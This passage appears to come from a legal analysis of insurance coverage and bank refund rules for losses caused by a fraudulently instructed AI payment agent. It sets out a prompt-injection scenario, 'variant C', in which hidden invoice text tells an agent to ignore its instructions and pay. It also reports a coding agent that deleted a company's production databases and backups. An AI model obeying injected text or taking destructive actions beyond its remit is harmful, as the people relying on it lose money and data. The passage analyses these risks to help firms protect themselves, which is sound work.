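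In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit appeals court upheld an award to Medidata of $5,841,787.37, including interest. Medidata's policy covered fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system, and the court held that the code disguising the sender was such an entry. The insurer argued that the loss wasn't direct because employees had made the transfer. The court replied that New York courts generally equate a direct loss with proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the loss for the law to count it. It held that the employees' actions did not break the connection, because they thought they were obeying a senior colleague.

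A week later, the Sixth Circuit also ruled for the customer in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), on policy wording almost identical to Apache's. A Michigan manufacturer had sent $834,107.76 to someone impersonating its Chinese supplier. Its staff had confirmed that the supplier's work was finished, chosen which invoices to pay, typed in the new bank details and approved the transfers. The court held that the fraudulent emails had induced all these steps, and that the manufacturer lost its money as soon as it made each transfer, "the point of no return". The court rejected Travelers' argument that computer fraud meant hacking, saying that Travelers could have written that limit into the policy.

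Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the cases. The courts applied the laws of Texas, New York and Michigan, Medidata's policy was worded differently, and the fraudsters in *Apache* also used the telephone. But *Apache* and *American Tooling* are hard to reconcile, because both companies had nearly the same clause and both paid real debts into a fraudster's account. The Sixth Circuit's reading in *American Tooling* seems better, because courts generally interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, and other insurers had already written narrower definitions of computer fraud. The Sixth Circuit's decision also carries more weight as precedent, since the other two courts issued theirs in forms that do not normally bind later cases.

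Lion Specialty's *Three Courts Rulings. Wild Challenges To Your Policy Language* reports that an Illinois federal court has since found a "direct loss" where employees wired money in response to emails from their finance chief's compromised account.

### Is a payment by an injected agent computer fraud?

In variant C, the instruction came from outside, the firm's computer worked as designed and the fraudster deceived no employee. The firm would want the loss to count as computer fraud, because the policy's social-engineering section usually covers a loss only if someone misled an employee.

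The firm has a good argument for coverage under wording like Apache's. The fraudster used a computer to send the invoice, and the invoice caused a transfer. In *Apache*, a phone call and a supervisor's approval came between the email and the payment, but here no person acted after the email arrived. The loss is therefore more direct than the losses that Medidata and American Tooling recovered. Under wording like Medidata's, the firm could argue that the hidden text was a fraudulent entry of data that changed how its system behaved.

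One exclusion in *American Tooling* would also be easier for the firm to avoid if an agent entered the data. It removed cover for losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the company's computer system, and an agent isn't a natural person. The Sixth Circuit declined to apply the exclusion for a different reason.

The insurer's best argument comes from *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), decided by New York's highest court. Healthcare providers had billed an insurance company for services that nobody performed, and the company's computers had paid most of the claims automatically. The court refused cover under a computer fraud clause because the providers had permission to submit claims and the fraud was in the claims' content. The 20-person firm also invites suppliers to email invoices to its agent. In *Pestmaster v. Travelers* (2016), a case about a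 payroll contractor, the Ninth Circuit read "fraudulently cause a transfer" as requiring an unauthorised transfer. The insurer could add that the firm had authorised its agent to pay any invoice up to $50,000.

A court might decide this by looking at what the text in the invoice did. If the invoice simply billed the firm for goods it never ordered and the agent believed it, the case is close to *Universal American*. If hidden text told the agent to ignore its instructions and pay, the fraudster interfered with the software, which is closer to the disguised sender in *Medidata*. The firm would then have the better argument, though probably not in a court that follows *Apache*. But the more an injected invoice resembles an ordinary lie, as in OpenAI's comparison with social engineering, the easier it is for an insurer to refuse the claim.

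Cyber insurance may not help either. Many cyber policies require unauthorised access to a computer system, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) calls prompt injection a prime example of a new grey area because an attacker can succeed without such access. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has tried to remove the doubt. Its *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* states that the company's definition of a "security failure" includes AI-specific events. But its example of a covered prompt injection is the theft of customer data, and its example of a covered payment involves an employee deceived by a cloned voice. Neither example quite matches variant C, so a buyer should ask whether the policy covers it before signing.

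### AI exclusions and AI cover in 2026

ISO drafts standard wording for much of the US insurance market. In January 2026, it introduced three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers claims by other people against the policyholder. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that these exclusions can remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. An insurer can choose which of the three exclusions to add to a policy.

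ISO's definition of generative AI covers any learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The model in an invoice agent would qualify. But the exclusions would not affect a claim for the firm's own stolen money, because general liability insurance would not have paid it anyway.

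The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI, including claims over a customer's failure to notice that a third party had used AI to produce something. As of July, nobody seemed to know how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions, although a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal expected insurers to adopt some version quickly in most kinds of insurance.

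Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. For example, BOXX added explicit AI and deepfake cover to its business policy in July, according to Recamara's *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy* (2026).

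Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, warns that a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Salangsang also describes how a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used a valid credential and nobody had attacked it, so a policy that requires an intruder might not apply. Claims Journal reports that when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify it as a "non-cyber event".

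Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Testudo began selling AI liability insurance to mid-sized companies and Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million. In March, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small businesses. These are mainly liability products, so they could help the firm if its agent harmed a customer or, as in variant E, a supplier, but they would not necessarily replace money stolen from the firm itself.

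Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, 52.7% appeared to be covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. The researchers treat the 52.7% as an upper limit because they relied on marketing material rather than signed policies. No insurer had publicly committed to covering or excluding the "lethal trifecta" of abilities that the invoice agent has. The researchers think a customer should first remove one of the three.

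Insurers also worry that one fault in a popular model could hit thousands of customers at once. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude such events. If a prompt injection works on every copy of an agent, a firm that loses money to it might therefore have less cover than if it had been the only victim.

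### When a US bank has to refund a payment

US payment rules depend heavily on whether the account belongs to a consumer or a business. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers. If someone makes an unauthorised electronic transfer from a consumer's account, the consumer usually loses at most $50 if he reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days, and at most $500 if he takes longer. He can lose more if he ignores his bank statements for more than 60 days.

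An exception applies when the consumer gave someone else access. If a man lends his daughter his card to buy groceries and she buys a television, he bears the cost unless he had already told the bank she was no longer allowed to use it. A bank could compare an AI agent to the daughter, because the customer gave it his login details and it exceeded his instructions.

If the agent obeyed injected text, the customer can reasonably argue that the transfer was unauthorised. Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's access details through fraud, and here the fraudster took control of the agent without the customer's permission. The exception also refers to a "person", which an agent is not, though a bank might say that the customer gave access to the company that runs it. The rule was not written with software that can follow a stranger's instructions in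 mind, so it would be better for regulators to settle the point before courts have to.

Business transfers usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is much less generous to the customer. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If a payment order passes that procedure, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody at the business authorised the order. The bank must prove that the procedure was commercially reasonable and that, in good faith, it followed the procedure and any written limits the customer had set on its payments.

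The customer can still recover an unauthorised payment by proving that it was not caused by someone the customer had trusted with payments, or by someone who got into its payment systems or obtained its security details from a source it controlled. In variant C, the firm could argue that the fraudster fits none of these descriptions, because he only sent an email. The bank would reply that the firm had authorised its agent to pay invoices, or that controlling the agent amounted to getting into the firm's payment system. The bank's position seems stronger, because it received a valid order and could not see the invoice.

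In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that a company had to bear the loss after thieves used its login details to steal $440,000. The company had turned down the bank's offer of a system that required a second employee to approve each payment, and this counted against it. A firm that declines the same protection so that its AI agent can work without interruption could also have to bear its losses.

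### Refunds in the UK and the EU

UK payment rules protect deceived customers better than US crime insurance usually does. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The rule covers domestic bank transfers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The rule protects consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, so it would not cover the 20-person firm.

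Under the UK rule, someone who delegates a payment to an AI agent could have less protection than someone who is deceived into paying the same invoice herself. If a fraudster deceives the owner of a five-person business into paying, the bank normally has to reimburse her. If he deceives only her agent, the bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. She would then have to claim that the payment was unauthorised, and the bank could answer that she had given the agent permission to pay.

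EU banks must generally refund unauthorised payments too, but a customer who was tricked into authorising one has much weaker rights. In November 2025, the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which does not apply yet. It would make banks refund customers when a fraudster has impersonated the bank. That rule would not help in variant D, where the fraudster pretended to be a supplier.

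Another EU rule, already in force, could be more useful to the firm. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. A bank that fails to check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. However, businesses that send payments in batches can opt out, and a warning achieves little if the agent's software makes the payment anyway. The vendor should make the software stop and refer any mismatch to a person.

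### Disputed purchases by shopping agents

Card networks are building payment schemes for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce replace the customer's card number with a token that the network can tie to a particular agent. The customer can set conditions such as a spending limit, and Visa says the information it receives about each purchase will help manage disputes. Such records make it easier to show that an agent exceeded its limits, but they are less useful when it buys the wrong thing within those limits. Those disputes fall under the ordinary card rules and the merchant's refund policy.

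In an interview for *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026), Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti gives the example of an agent that is allowed to manage payments of up to $5,000 and sends $4,000 that the account's owner never intended to pay. The payment passes every technical check, and the owner still loses the money. Shufti sells a service for verifying agents, so it had little to gain from admitting this, which makes the warning more credible. *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks* (Howcroft, 2026) reports that banks including NatWest and Bank of America have also warned that shopping agents could increase fraud.

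### The $40,000 under one policy and one payment rule

Suppose the 20-person firm is in the United States and has a crime policy with a $5,000 deductible. The policy covers up to $500,000 for computer fraud, in wording like Apache's, and the same amount for employee theft. It covers social engineering up to a sub-limit of $25,000, but only if staff confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file. The sub-limit is illustrative and well below the range Lion Specialty gives. Article 4A governs the firm's payments, and the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure.

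| Variant | Insurer pays | Bank refunds | Firm is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken login check | $35,000 | Probably nothing | $5,000 |
| B: dishonest employee | $35,000 | Nothing | $5,000 |
| C: poisoned invoice | $35,000 or nothing | Probably nothing | $5,000 or $40,000 |
| D: deceived employee | Nothing | Nothing | $40,000 |

Variant A is the kind of hacking that insurers had in mind when they began selling computer fraud cover. The bank would probably owe nothing, because the outsider got into the firm's own system and the payment order passed the agreed checks.

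In variant B, the firm claims under the section on employee theft. Many crime policies cover such theft even if the policyholder can't identify the employee responsible, so a shared password doesn't necessarily defeat the claim. The firm would still have to show that an employee, not an outsider, took the money.

In variant C, $35,000 depends on whether a court accepts that the injected text was computer fraud. The firm could avoid this dispute by asking its insurer for an endorsement stating that a fraudulent instruction to an agent counts as computer fraud. It could also give its bank a written instruction to pay only accounts on an approved list. If the bank still paid the fraudster's account, the firm would have a much stronger claim to a refund.

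In variant D, the employee relied on a call from the fraudster and never called the supplier back, so he did not meet the policy's condition. Without that condition, the insurer would pay $25,000 and the firm would lose $15,000. The condition makes the cover worth rather little, because a call to the supplier's real number would usually have exposed the fraud and prevented the loss. The firm might claim under the computer fraud section instead, but its case would be weaker than Apache's because this fraudster used only a telephone.
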